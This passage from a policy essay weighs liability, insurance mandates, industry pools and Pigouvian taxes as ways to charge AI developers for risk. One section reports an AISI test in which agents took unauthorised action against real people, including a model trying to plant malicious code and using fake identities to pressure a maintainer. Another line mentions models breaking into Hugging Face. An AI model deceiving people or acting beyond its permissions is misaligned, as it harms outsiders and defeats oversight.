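- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
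- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

If, for illustration, M were $1 million and F were 3, the developer would owe $99 million for a $10 million harm that involved two of the conditions, and about $2.7 billion if the harm involved five. A jury would have to decide only what the system did and how much the victims lost, so the award would depend on evidence from the incident.

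But the values of M and F still reflect someone's view of the danger. If F were 2, the developer would owe $352 million in the five-condition case, about an eighth as much. Hanson hopes that people who agree on the general policy could then argue over these values. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, since it gives every condition equal weight, and that juries would still have a lot of discretion, since some conditions are matters of degree. He prefers to aim at the quantity that matters, even if it is hard to estimate.

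Hanson's rule would be easier to apply, and Weil's would come closer to the true risk if juries could estimate that risk. A legislature could write either formula into a statute, but Weil thinks judges are unlikely to bind juries to a formula on their own initiative. Hanson describes himself as less worried than some about extreme scenarios, but he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, as saying that Hanson's rule might help if it were enforced worldwide.

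### Legal limits and near misses without a plaintiff

Current American law would block most of the awards Weil proposes. Plaintiffs can get punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. If the compensable harm in the drug trial totaled $100 million, the plaintiff with 1% of it would have lost $1 million, and an $800 million award would be 800 times that loss. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil recommends, but not the constitutional limit. That limit matters most when the harm was small and the risk was large, which is also when Weil's proposal would make the most difference.

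The proposal could also encourage developers to suppress small failures. Suppose a developer faces $100 million in compensatory damages and $80 billion in punitive damages, and can cut the compensable harm by 90% without reducing the risk of catastrophe. It would save $90 million in compensation. A strength of Weil's formula is that the developer would still owe the full $80 billion, because each remaining plaintiff would get a larger share. But if the developer eliminated all the compensable harm, nobody could sue and it would owe no punitive damages, even though a catastrophe was just as likely as before.

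Weil acknowledges that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots (limited harms that reveal the possibility of much larger ones) without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes putting heavy weight on elasticity. This would discourage superficial fixes as long as some plaintiffs remained, but if nobody were harmed, no court would have a case in which to weigh it.

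Some near misses have no plaintiff even though nobody suppressed anything. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of seven models. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

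*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the episode as serious but says it caused no real-world harm. Because there was no compensable loss, CP is zero in Weil's formula, so the punitive damages are also zero, whatever the value of N. In Hanson's formula, M is above zero because the model acted as an agent, had a wide range of abilities and deceived people. With the values used earlier, the bill would still be $27 million. But his rule is for AI systems that cause harm, and someone would have to bring the claim. A court might also hold AISI responsible, since it chose the test conditions.

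AISI's investigators found that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent, and only narrowly. If the maintainer had approved the code and a few companies had lost money, the developer could have faced an enormous charge under Weil's proposal, even though the model had behaved no differently. A developer's bill therefore depends heavily on whether a near miss happens to cause some slight harm.

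### Turning a possible disaster into a premium

If the law required developers to insure against the harm they might cause, they would pay for the risk every year, even before any accident or near miss. Weil's paper recommends such a requirement for training and releasing advanced systems. A response to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests that the most ambitious laboratories should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

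The insurance requirement would depend on developers being liable for harm. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on an earlier version of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer would owe nothing for a harm, its liability insurer would owe nothing either and would have no reason to charge for the risk.

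An insurer sets a premium by estimating the claims it expects to pay and adding its expenses, the cost of the capital it holds in reserve and a profit. As an invented example, suppose a developer needs $10 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 0.5% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected claims are $50 million a year, and adding 30% for the other items brings the premium to $65 million. If better safeguards lowered the insurer's estimate to 0.1%, the premium would fall to $13 million. The developer would save $52 million a year in premiums by adopting the safeguards, even if it thought there was no real danger.

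An optimistic developer can ignore the threat of damages, but if insurance is required, it can't ignore the premium. In the AXRP interview, Weil argues that developers would have to convince an insurance company, which he expects to be far more cautious than they are because it loses money if it charges too little. The premium still reflects assumed danger, but the insurer makes the assumption instead of the developer.

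Competition among insurers weakens that argument, because the insurer that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price. Policy limits also weaken it, because they cap the insurer's liability. An insurer that has sold $10 billion of cover has no more reason than the developer to care whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $500 billion.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that knows someone else will pay has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a framework for judging whether insurance will make accidents more or less likely overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but says the company did not fund the research.

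He first asks what keeps uninsured firms from taking enough care. They may be judgment-proof, competing for market share, hoping for a government bailout, or run by overconfident founders. The more of these distortions there are, the more an insurer could improve matters. He finds less room for improvement with small risks and with products that hurt their own buyers, because customers already punish careless sellers. He finds the most room with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, the kind of harm that ordinary liability handles worst.

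An insurer can reduce the risk of harm by leaving customers to bear part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, inspecting customers, insisting on precautions, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Whether they do depends on the customers, the type of risk, the insurer and the structure of the market.

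Trout applies this to the leading AI developers and concludes that insurance could do a lot of good but is unlikely to do so by default. He would require developers to insure only against the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude, not everyday ones, and design the requirement so that a single specialised insurer emerged to cover a few major developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A monopoly would have no competitors to undercut it, and with only a handful of very large customers, it could afford to inspect each one closely.

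He would also bar developers from relying on pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries owned by the companies they insure. Unless a captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers, the developer is only setting aside its own money, and nobody independent judges the risk.

### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance is the most relevant test so far. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to reduce policyholders' exposure to attacks, and that AI will be at least as hard for insurers in many cases.

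Insurers started with little data on cyberattacks. Companies generally did not have to report an attack unless personal information leaked, so most did not. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data a poor guide to future losses. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

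Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details such as how a company had configured its encryption. Closer inspection might have driven customers to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often saved nothing on its insurance. In the invented example, the careful and careless developers would pay the same premium, so there would be no $52 million reward for better safeguards.

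Insurers did not know which precautions to demand either. Their claims records often failed to show what protections a victim had, partly because the lawyers insurers hired to oversee investigations did not want to create evidence for later lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the insurers helped customers limit their liability without making them much safer. They expect insurers to do better with AI risks that produce many visible accidents, such as crashes of driverless cars.

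The ransomware episode also shows that premiums can respond to actual harm without a new law, since they rose across the market once attacks became more costly. But they rose after the losses, and they did not distinguish well between customers. If a catastrophe has never happened, there are no earlier claims to push the premium up.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* views the record more favourably, crediting insurers' worries in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require this and other common controls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best.

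*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts most of the criticism but draws a different lesson from it. Cyber insurers never had shared incident data, auditable standards or a way to see inside their customers' systems, so the report recommends building all three for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff largely agree about incident data, since they want regulators to require incident reporting rather than leave it to insurers.

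*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers test each customer's system and use the scores to set the price, because past claims are scarce and AI agents are changing too fast for historical data to be of much use. AIUC already requires customers to pass an audit and quarterly outside evaluations, according to CSIS. Testing answers the complaint about questionnaires, at least for ordinary failures that a test can reproduce. It is a weaker answer for catastrophes, because even if a test shows that a model can help with an attack, the insurer would still have to guess how often that ability would lead to a disaster and how much the disaster would cost.

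### What insurers cover now

Most companies' existing insurance policies don't mention AI, but insurers generally accept that they cover it. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and point out that insurers have mostly not priced it. A premium set without accounting for AI does not rise or fall with AI risk.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Not every insurer that gets permission will use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

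An industry analysis that CSIS reproduces compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. Cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by defective AI was still available. Specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

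The developers themselves can get more cover, but not enough. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that make frontier models. Insurers most fear a single mistake by an AI provider that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurance depends on most customers not having accidents in the same year, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

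Because of these limits, a mandate could make it impossible for developers to operate legally, for example if the law required $10 billion of cover and nobody would sell more than a few hundred million. The LessWrong writer's first reaction to Hanson's proposal was that it amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might welcome a ban, but a sceptic would reasonably see it as a strict rule based on assumed danger, since developers would have to stop even if their models never hurt anyone. Insurers may also refuse cover because they cannot measure a risk, even if it later turns out to be small.

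The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argued in May 2026 that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and that a dedicated market would develop, as one did for cyber risks. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could provide billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate. But CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, and even several billion dollars would pay for only a small part of the damage from the disasters that worry people most.

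### Spreading the bill across an industry

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident at a price electricity companies could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act provides money for victims in two layers and caps what the industry has to pay.

The owner of each nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance for harm outside the site, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that adds $15 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge, if imposed, would raise the maximum contribution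 to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion.

A serious accident anywhere costs every owner money, so owners have a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, also avoids requiring cover that nobody sells, by setting the required first layer for these reactors at the maximum that private insurers make available. A similar rule for AI would start with a low requirement and raise it as the market grew, without a new law each time. But the requirement would depend on how much cover insurers were willing to sell, and they might become less willing as AI became more dangerous.

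The nuclear scheme has large gaps as a way of making cost follow danger. Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, so until then it works like the threat of damages. The maximum contribution is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. The industry's payments are capped at about $16 billion, roughly 3% of the cost of the catastrophe in World C.

CSIS warns against copying the scheme directly. Reactors are few, stand in known places and answer to one regulator, while a flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a strong objection to covering every company that deploys AI, but a weaker one to covering only the developers of the most advanced models, who are also few and easy to identify. However, each member of a small group would have to pay more. Six developers would each have to contribute $2.5 billion to match the nuclear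 industry's second layer.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for shared residual liability, which would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Sharing liability would give the companies a financial reason to monitor one another. Five companies that could each pay $100 billion could together cover the $500 billion event in World C.

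The arrangement would raise the limit on how much damage could be paid for, but there would still be a limit. Oxford Law Blogs cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 32 times what those five companies could pay. A careful company would also be paying for its competitors' mistakes, which it might have little power to prevent. A mutual could reduce this unfairness by charging riskier members higher premiums and refusing to insure the worst. For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest combining a developers' mutual with government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs.

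### The state as the last insurer

No pool of companies could pay for a disaster that killed a large part of the population. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes that the government insure AI developers against such risks and require them to pay for the insurance. Each developer's fee would depend on the estimated risk from its own activities, so developers could pay less by taking more care.

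The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Developers would have a reason to call their own systems safe, so Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and answers that prove more common than the group predicted score higher. Under certain assumptions, experts score highest by answering honestly. But honest experts can still be wrong, and their answers can't be checked against catastrophes that have never happened.

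A government promise to compensate victims would mean little after human extinction, but the scheme would still influence developers because they would owe the fee every year, whether or not anyone had been hurt. In that respect, the fee would be a Pigouvian levy.

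## Setting a levy on expected harm

Trout's government insurance fee would cover only the disasters that no company could pay for. A Pigouvian levy applies to external harm of any size, and developers owe it whether or not the state later compensates anyone.

Suppose a firm earns a profit of B(q) from q units of some activity, its customers pay what the product is worth to them, and outsiders can expect harm of H(q). Without a levy, the firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. Society does best if the firm stops earlier, at the quantity q* where the profit from one more unit equals the expected harm from it:

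B′(q*) = H′(q*)

A firm that has to pay t for each unit will stop where B′(q) = t. The state can therefore bring the firm to q* by setting

t = H′(q*).

This is the Pigouvian rule: the charge per unit equals the external harm to be expected from one more unit.

A levy equal to the expected harm suits carbon dioxide well, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. If the damage were $50, the state would charge everyone $50 a tonne. A factory that earned $80 by emitting a tonne would pay and carry on, while one that earned $30 would stop, and the state would not need to know either figure. Economists agree on the tonne as the unit, though they dispute how much damage it does, but they would have to choose a unit for AI before they could set a levy on it.

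### Choosing what to tax

A model's size is an obvious basis for the levy, since developers know it before any harm occurs. In a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale suggest taxing training according to the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model) multiplied by the amount of training data. Small models would be exempt. The tax is meant to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence without burdening narrower systems, such as a model that detects skin cancer.

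As an illustration, they suppose that ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 45 terabytes of text. They also suppose that its developer should owe $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of the training run, and work backwards from that sum to the tax rate. They call the result a Pigouvian tax, but the $1 billion is the amount they wanted the developer to pay, not an estimate of the harm ChatGPT would do.

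Two models of equal size can differ greatly in danger. One developer might spend six months testing its model, watch for misuse and secure the weights. Another might train a model just as large, remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests and let anyone download the weights. A levy on parameters, data or computing power would charge both developers the same. Weil makes this objection to taxing AI by size in the AXRP interview. He wants to charge more to companies that take fewer precautions, so that the law taxes misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) rather than AI in general.

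Technical progress also weakens the link between size and danger. Sammet and Wale consider what would happen if developers reached a dangerous capability with half as many parameters as expected. Under their formula, a prohibitive fee of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. A fee that rose steeply only near the expected size might fall to almost nothing. They choose their simpler formula partly for this reason and partly because developers would gain nothing by splitting their training data into smaller batches.

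The order in which developers reach a capability may matter too. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal points out that the first company to train a more capable model advances the whole field, while a company that later trains a similar one advances it much less. Risk therefore doesn't rise in proportion to the number of AI developers, whereas 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times as much harm as one. The commenter suggests taxing only models with at least, say, 30% as many parameters as the leading model. If the leader had 1 trillion parameters, a model with 500 billion would exceed the threshold by 200 billion and pay tax on the excess. Once the leader had 2 trillion, the threshold would be 600 billion, and a new model with 500 billion would pay nothing.

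This makes sense if the main danger is a race towards ever more capable systems. It makes less sense for misuse, because a model that can help criminals can still do so after a larger one appears. The fifth developer to reach a capability may even add more risk than the first, if it publishes its model's weights and the earlier four did not.

A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, would rise with use rather than size. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charged. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify it from outside the model, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system directly.

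Tokens are a poor measure of danger. A thousand tokens of recipes and a thousand tokens of phishing emails would incur the same tax. Tokens don't even measure text consistently, since the same sentence can take a different number of tokens in another language or another company's model. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different families of models. They would also exempt sales to businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. That exemption is reasonable for a tax on consumption, but an AI agent that robs someone does the same harm whether a business or a consumer is using it.

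Taxes on tokens or revenue also do not cover models that have not been sold. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a tax on sales would have collected nothing from that test.

The remaining option is to measure the risk or harm itself. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes scoring each AI program on problems such as false statements, racial bias and use of copyrighted material, and basing its income tax on the scores. This is closer to a Pigouvian levy than a tax on size, but it works best for frequent, countable harms.

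Avi-Yonah's choice of an income tax is also a problem, because an AI program that makes no profit would owe nothing however badly it scored. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Avi-Yonah would also encourage companies to put each program in a separate corporate shell, by making them fully liable for its harms otherwise. The shell would let the state tax the program separately from the company's other business. But it would also limit how much victims could collect from the parent company, so the reform could make developers judgment-proof.

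### Setting the rate

Once the state has chosen a unit, someone has to decide how much harm to expect from it. An agency could revise the rate more often than a legislature. Sammet and Wale doubt that every country would adjust its rate honestly and suggest an international body, perhaps under the United Nations. Without one, a developer could train its models wherever the rate was lowest. Avi-Yonah and Irwin and colleagues would avoid this by taxing AI where its users live, but this would miss models without users.

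Whoever sets the rate must rely on someone's estimate of the danger. In the earlier three-world example, the sceptic expects $1.1 billion of external harm over five years and the worried person expects $103 billion. The table shows the fixed levy the state would charge under each estimate.

| | External harm over five years | Levy set on the sceptic's beliefs | Levy set on the worried person's beliefs |
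|---|---|---|---|
| World A | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $103 billion |
| World B | $10 billion | $1.1 billion | $103 billion |
| World C | $500.06 billion | $1.1 billion | $103 billion |

The state sets the levy before anyone knows which world is the real one, so the levy depends on the assumed danger and is the same in every world. The sceptic's levy is 11 times the harm in World A and about 0.2% of the harm in World C. The worried person's levy is ten times the harm in World B, or more than $20 billion a year. A firm that could not earn that much would have to close, even in World A.

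A levy has the advantage that the developer pays before the harm occurs. If the state collected it in equal yearly instalments, the sceptic's levy would bring in about $0.65 billion by the end of year three, and the worried person's about $62 billion. In World C, where the catastrophe comes in year four, strict liability would have brought in only $60 million by then. A developer that thinks its product is harmless also has to pay the levy, as it would an insurance premium.

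### Giving credit for safety work

A levy paid in advance gives a developer a reason to be more careful only if it falls when the developer reduces the expected harm. In another earlier example, a release would earn $60 million and cause an expected $80 million of external harm, and an experimental safeguard would cost $20 million and cut that harm to $30 million. If the levy is $80 million with or without the safeguard, the developer cancels the release, and society loses the $10 million that a safer release would have been worth. If the safeguard lowers the levy to $30 million, the developer buys it, releases the product and makes $10 million.

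The right credit equals the harm that a precaution prevents, which can be very different from what the precaution costs. Most proposals reward spending instead, because it is easier to measure. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, suggests a tax credit for safety research, a credit for consumers who buy AI products certified as safe, and surcharges for developers whose products endanger the public. American tax officials already judge whether companies' projects qualify for research credits, so they would have some relevant experience.

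Arbel recognises that a credit for safety spending could lead to "safety-washing", in which a company relabels ordinary development as safety research. The distinction is often unclear, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. Arbel would require detailed records and check companies' claims against industry benchmarks. But even genuine research can fail, and a credit for spending pays the same whether or not the research prevents harm.

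A credit based on results would bring back the disagreement about danger. Suppose a safeguard halves the probability of World C and makes World A correspondingly more likely. The worried person would estimate that it prevents about $50 billion of expected harm, and the sceptic would estimate $0.25 billion. Even though they agree about what the safeguard does, their estimates of the credit the developer should get would differ by a factor of 200.

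### Why Weil prefers liability

Weil has campaigned for a carbon tax, but he thinks an AI system's risk is too hard to price before the system is released. After a system causes harm, a court can learn from how it failed. A developer that expected to pay for such failures would in effect face a "misalignment tax", which Weil hopes would exceed the extra cost of building a safe system.

He adds that if the government could assess the risk well enough to set the right tax, it could simply decide whether to allow the release. He accepts that a tax might still be useful if the government were unsure about the benefits. A developer that knew its product would save many lives, and that customers would pay for it, could then pay the tax and release it.

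This is a strong argument against a levy on size, but a weaker one against any charge for expected harm. Weil himself turns to compulsory insurance for harm too large for a developer to pay for. Before release, an insurer would have to make much the same estimate that he doubts the government can make. His case depends on insurers estimating harm better than the government, and the cyber insurance record gives limited support for that.

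Developers also know in advance what they will owe under a levy, but not under liability. The uncertainty of liability can discourage useful products as well as harmful ones. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### What the economic models find

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate a levy for a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and the more capable it is, the more damage they do. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. The levy that corrects this in a given sector is

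levy = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

where:

- μ is the probability that the technology will prove disastrous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming.
- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- δ − γ is the yearly damage to society minus the part that the firm bears, per unit of Q.
- Q is the quality of the new technology.
- ρ − g is the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. Dividing by it turns a growing stream of yearly damage into a single sum.

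The paper's main numerical illustration uses values of 20% for μ, 5% for λ, 50% for η, 4% for ρ and 2.6% for g. For a sector where δ is 4 and γ is 2, the levy comes to 71% of the sector's output. If μ were 2%, the levy would be 7.1%. The 20% figure is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters, so the accuracy of the levy depends on that guess.

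With these values, society does best to adopt the technology gradually, over about 40 years. If g is 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, and the levy in the same sector starts at five times the sector's output. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because faster growth also means larger damage, and society loses little by waiting if the benefits will be enormous anyway. The result holds only when the possible damage is large compared with what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that a single rate for every sector cannot stop the most dangerous ones from adopting first if the firms in them bear little of the harm, which is one argument for temporarily barring some uses instead.

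The levy in this model responds to evidence. The disaster could come at any time, so each year without it lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. After ten such years, μ falls from 20% to about 13%, and the levy in the sector above falls from 71% of output to 47%.

Quiet years are less reassuring if a dangerous world looks safe until the catastrophe. In the three-worlds example, a quiet first year rules out World B but not World C. The sceptic's estimate of the five-year harm falls from $1.1 billion to about $0.6 billion, while the worried person's rises from $103 billion to about $143 billion. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so an agency that updated its levy every year could still face a growing dispute about the right rate.

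Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans assumes that people learn by using the technology, and finds that this can justify faster adoption if they can reverse that adoption later. A high early levy could then do harm by discouraging the use that would have shown whether the technology was safe.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider learning, but they drop the assumption that the state knows what developers believe. In their model, a developer can release a product to a limited number of people, see how harmful it is, and then decide whether to sell it to everyone. A levy on expected harm can almost completely correct the decision about selling to everyone, because even an optimistic developer has to pay society's estimate of the harm.

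The size of the trial is harder to correct with a levy. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it values the trial more than society does and exposes too many people to the product. A levy that offset this would have to depend on how optimistic the developer was, and developers would then pretend to be worried to pay less.

They find that a regulator does better by limiting the size of the trial and using the results to approve or block the full release. In their model, the best levy on the full release is either zero or the entire price of the product, which amounts to approving or blocking it. This supports Weil's remark about taxes and permission, and the reason is the one he gave: the regulator in the model already knows what the product is worth to its users.

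In an extension of the model, levies work better than damages when a firm cannot pay more than its sales revenue. Even if everyone agrees about the risk, damages based on actual harm then fail to produce the right decision at either stage, but a levy on expected harm still produces the right decision about the full release.

The case for trials and approval depends on two assumptions. The first is that society's beliefs about the risk are the right basis for judging every policy, which means that the regulator is right and the developer is too optimistic. A sceptic would dispute that. The second is that the developer can withdraw the product after the trial. If the developer can't, the best policy in the model is to permit or forbid the release at the start.

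Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what society should pay to make extinction less likely. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that to spend depends on how well the spending works. His main case assumes:

- a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years
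- that no amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk
- that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- that the welfare of future generations counts for nothing

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

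The calculation makes a good case that people who take a 1% risk seriously should want to spend far more than 1% of GDP on reducing it. It does not settle the argument with a sceptic who thinks the risk is much smaller, because with Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.1%. The calculation also gives only a total budget. It does not show how much any particular model adds to the risk, which regulators would need to know to set a Pigouvian levy. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

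### Taxes proposed so far

Avi-Yonah distinguishes taxes that raise revenue from taxes that change behaviour, and observes that an ideal tax of the second kind would raise nothing, because the behaviour would stop. Most current American proposals have a different purpose. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes the plans of progressives in Congress as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom.

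One reason for the interest in taxing AI is that the government could lose a lot of income if AI replaced workers. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. His 34 options include several taxes on external harm, such as charges for data centres' emissions and water use. But those harms come from the buildings and power plants, and would be the same whether the models were safe or dangerous.

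*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the main plans in Congress. The table compares them with the academic and independent proposals.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Creating jobs if AI causes unemployment |
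| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centres, plus a new excise tax | Covering disruption to communities and helping displaced workers |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly according to their data centres' energy use | Investing in workers |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, paid in shares | Giving the public a share of the wealth |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final users | Protecting government revenue and living standards |
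| Sammet and Wale | Parameters and training data | Slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence |
| Avi-Yonah | An AI program's income, at a rate based on its harm scores | Reducing measured harms |
| Arbel | Unsafe products, with credits for safety work | Rewarding safety |

Only the last three aim at danger from the models themselves. Under any of the plans in Congress, a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same tax as before. These taxes might still reduce the danger a little by making AI more expensive, but they would discourage safe and unsafe uses alike.

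The House bill comes closest to adjusting automatically, because its rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. They would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, but not if a model helped someone make a weapon.

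## Tying a tax rate to measured harm

The rate of a contingent tax on AI could follow a measure of the harm AI does to outsiders, rather than follow unemployment as the House bill's tax would. The most detailed model for such a tax comes from climate policy, where McKitrick has spent years developing a carbon tax whose rate follows the temperature.

### A tax that follows the temperature

McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, proposed that every country set its carbon tax by a one-line formula:

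tax per tonne = $20 × A

where A is the temperature anomaly in the tropical troposphere, in degrees Celsius, averaged over the previous three years. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the anomaly is the difference between its temperature and the average for 1979 to 1998. Two research groups that analyse satellite data put A at 0.18 and 0.29 degrees in 2007. Their mean was 0.235, which made the tax $4.70.

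The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, expected this region to warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees a decade. Warming at that rate would raise the tax by $4 to $24 a decade. But measurements showed that the region had warmed by only about 0.08 degrees over the previous ten years, equivalent to $1.60 of tax. If the region cooled enough, the tax would fall to zero and could become a subsidy for emissions. In the 2013 version, McKitrick suggested starting at about $10 a tonne. Under the highest warming forecasts, the tax would pass $200 by 2100.

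He openly expected the formula to bring the carbon tax to zero, and he liked it partly for that reason, because he thought zero was the best rate. People who feared rapid warming could support the same formula because they expected it to produce a high tax, although the economist Robert Murphy doubted that the two sides could agree on a starting rate.

Even this short formula leaves room for dispute. The 2007 paper applies the tax to each tonne of carbon equivalent, while a version that National Review quoted applies the same rate to each tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the second version makes the tax nearly four times as high.

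### Choosing the thermometer

McKitrick wanted a measurement that would respond quickly to carbon dioxide and barely to anything else. Climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm the tropical troposphere sooner and more strongly than the surface, while changes in the sun, the ozone layer or land use will affect it much less. Satellites and weather balloons also measure its temperature independently of each other.

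The choice of temperature data still affects the tax. The 2007 rate would have been $3.60 using only the lower of the two satellite estimates and $5.80 using only the higher. McKitrick also acknowledged that most data sets showed less warming in the tropical troposphere than at the tropical surface, contrary to the models. Someone worried about warming might therefore suspect a sceptic of choosing a measure that would rise slowly. He answered that anyone who trusted the models should expect this measure to rise fastest. But the models could be wrong about the troposphere and right about the damage at the surface, in which case the tax would stay too low.

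Temperatures also vary from year to year. In a reply in Murphy (2010), *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, McKitrick recommended averaging them over 12 to 36 months so that the tax would follow the trend.

### Why temperature can stand in for harm

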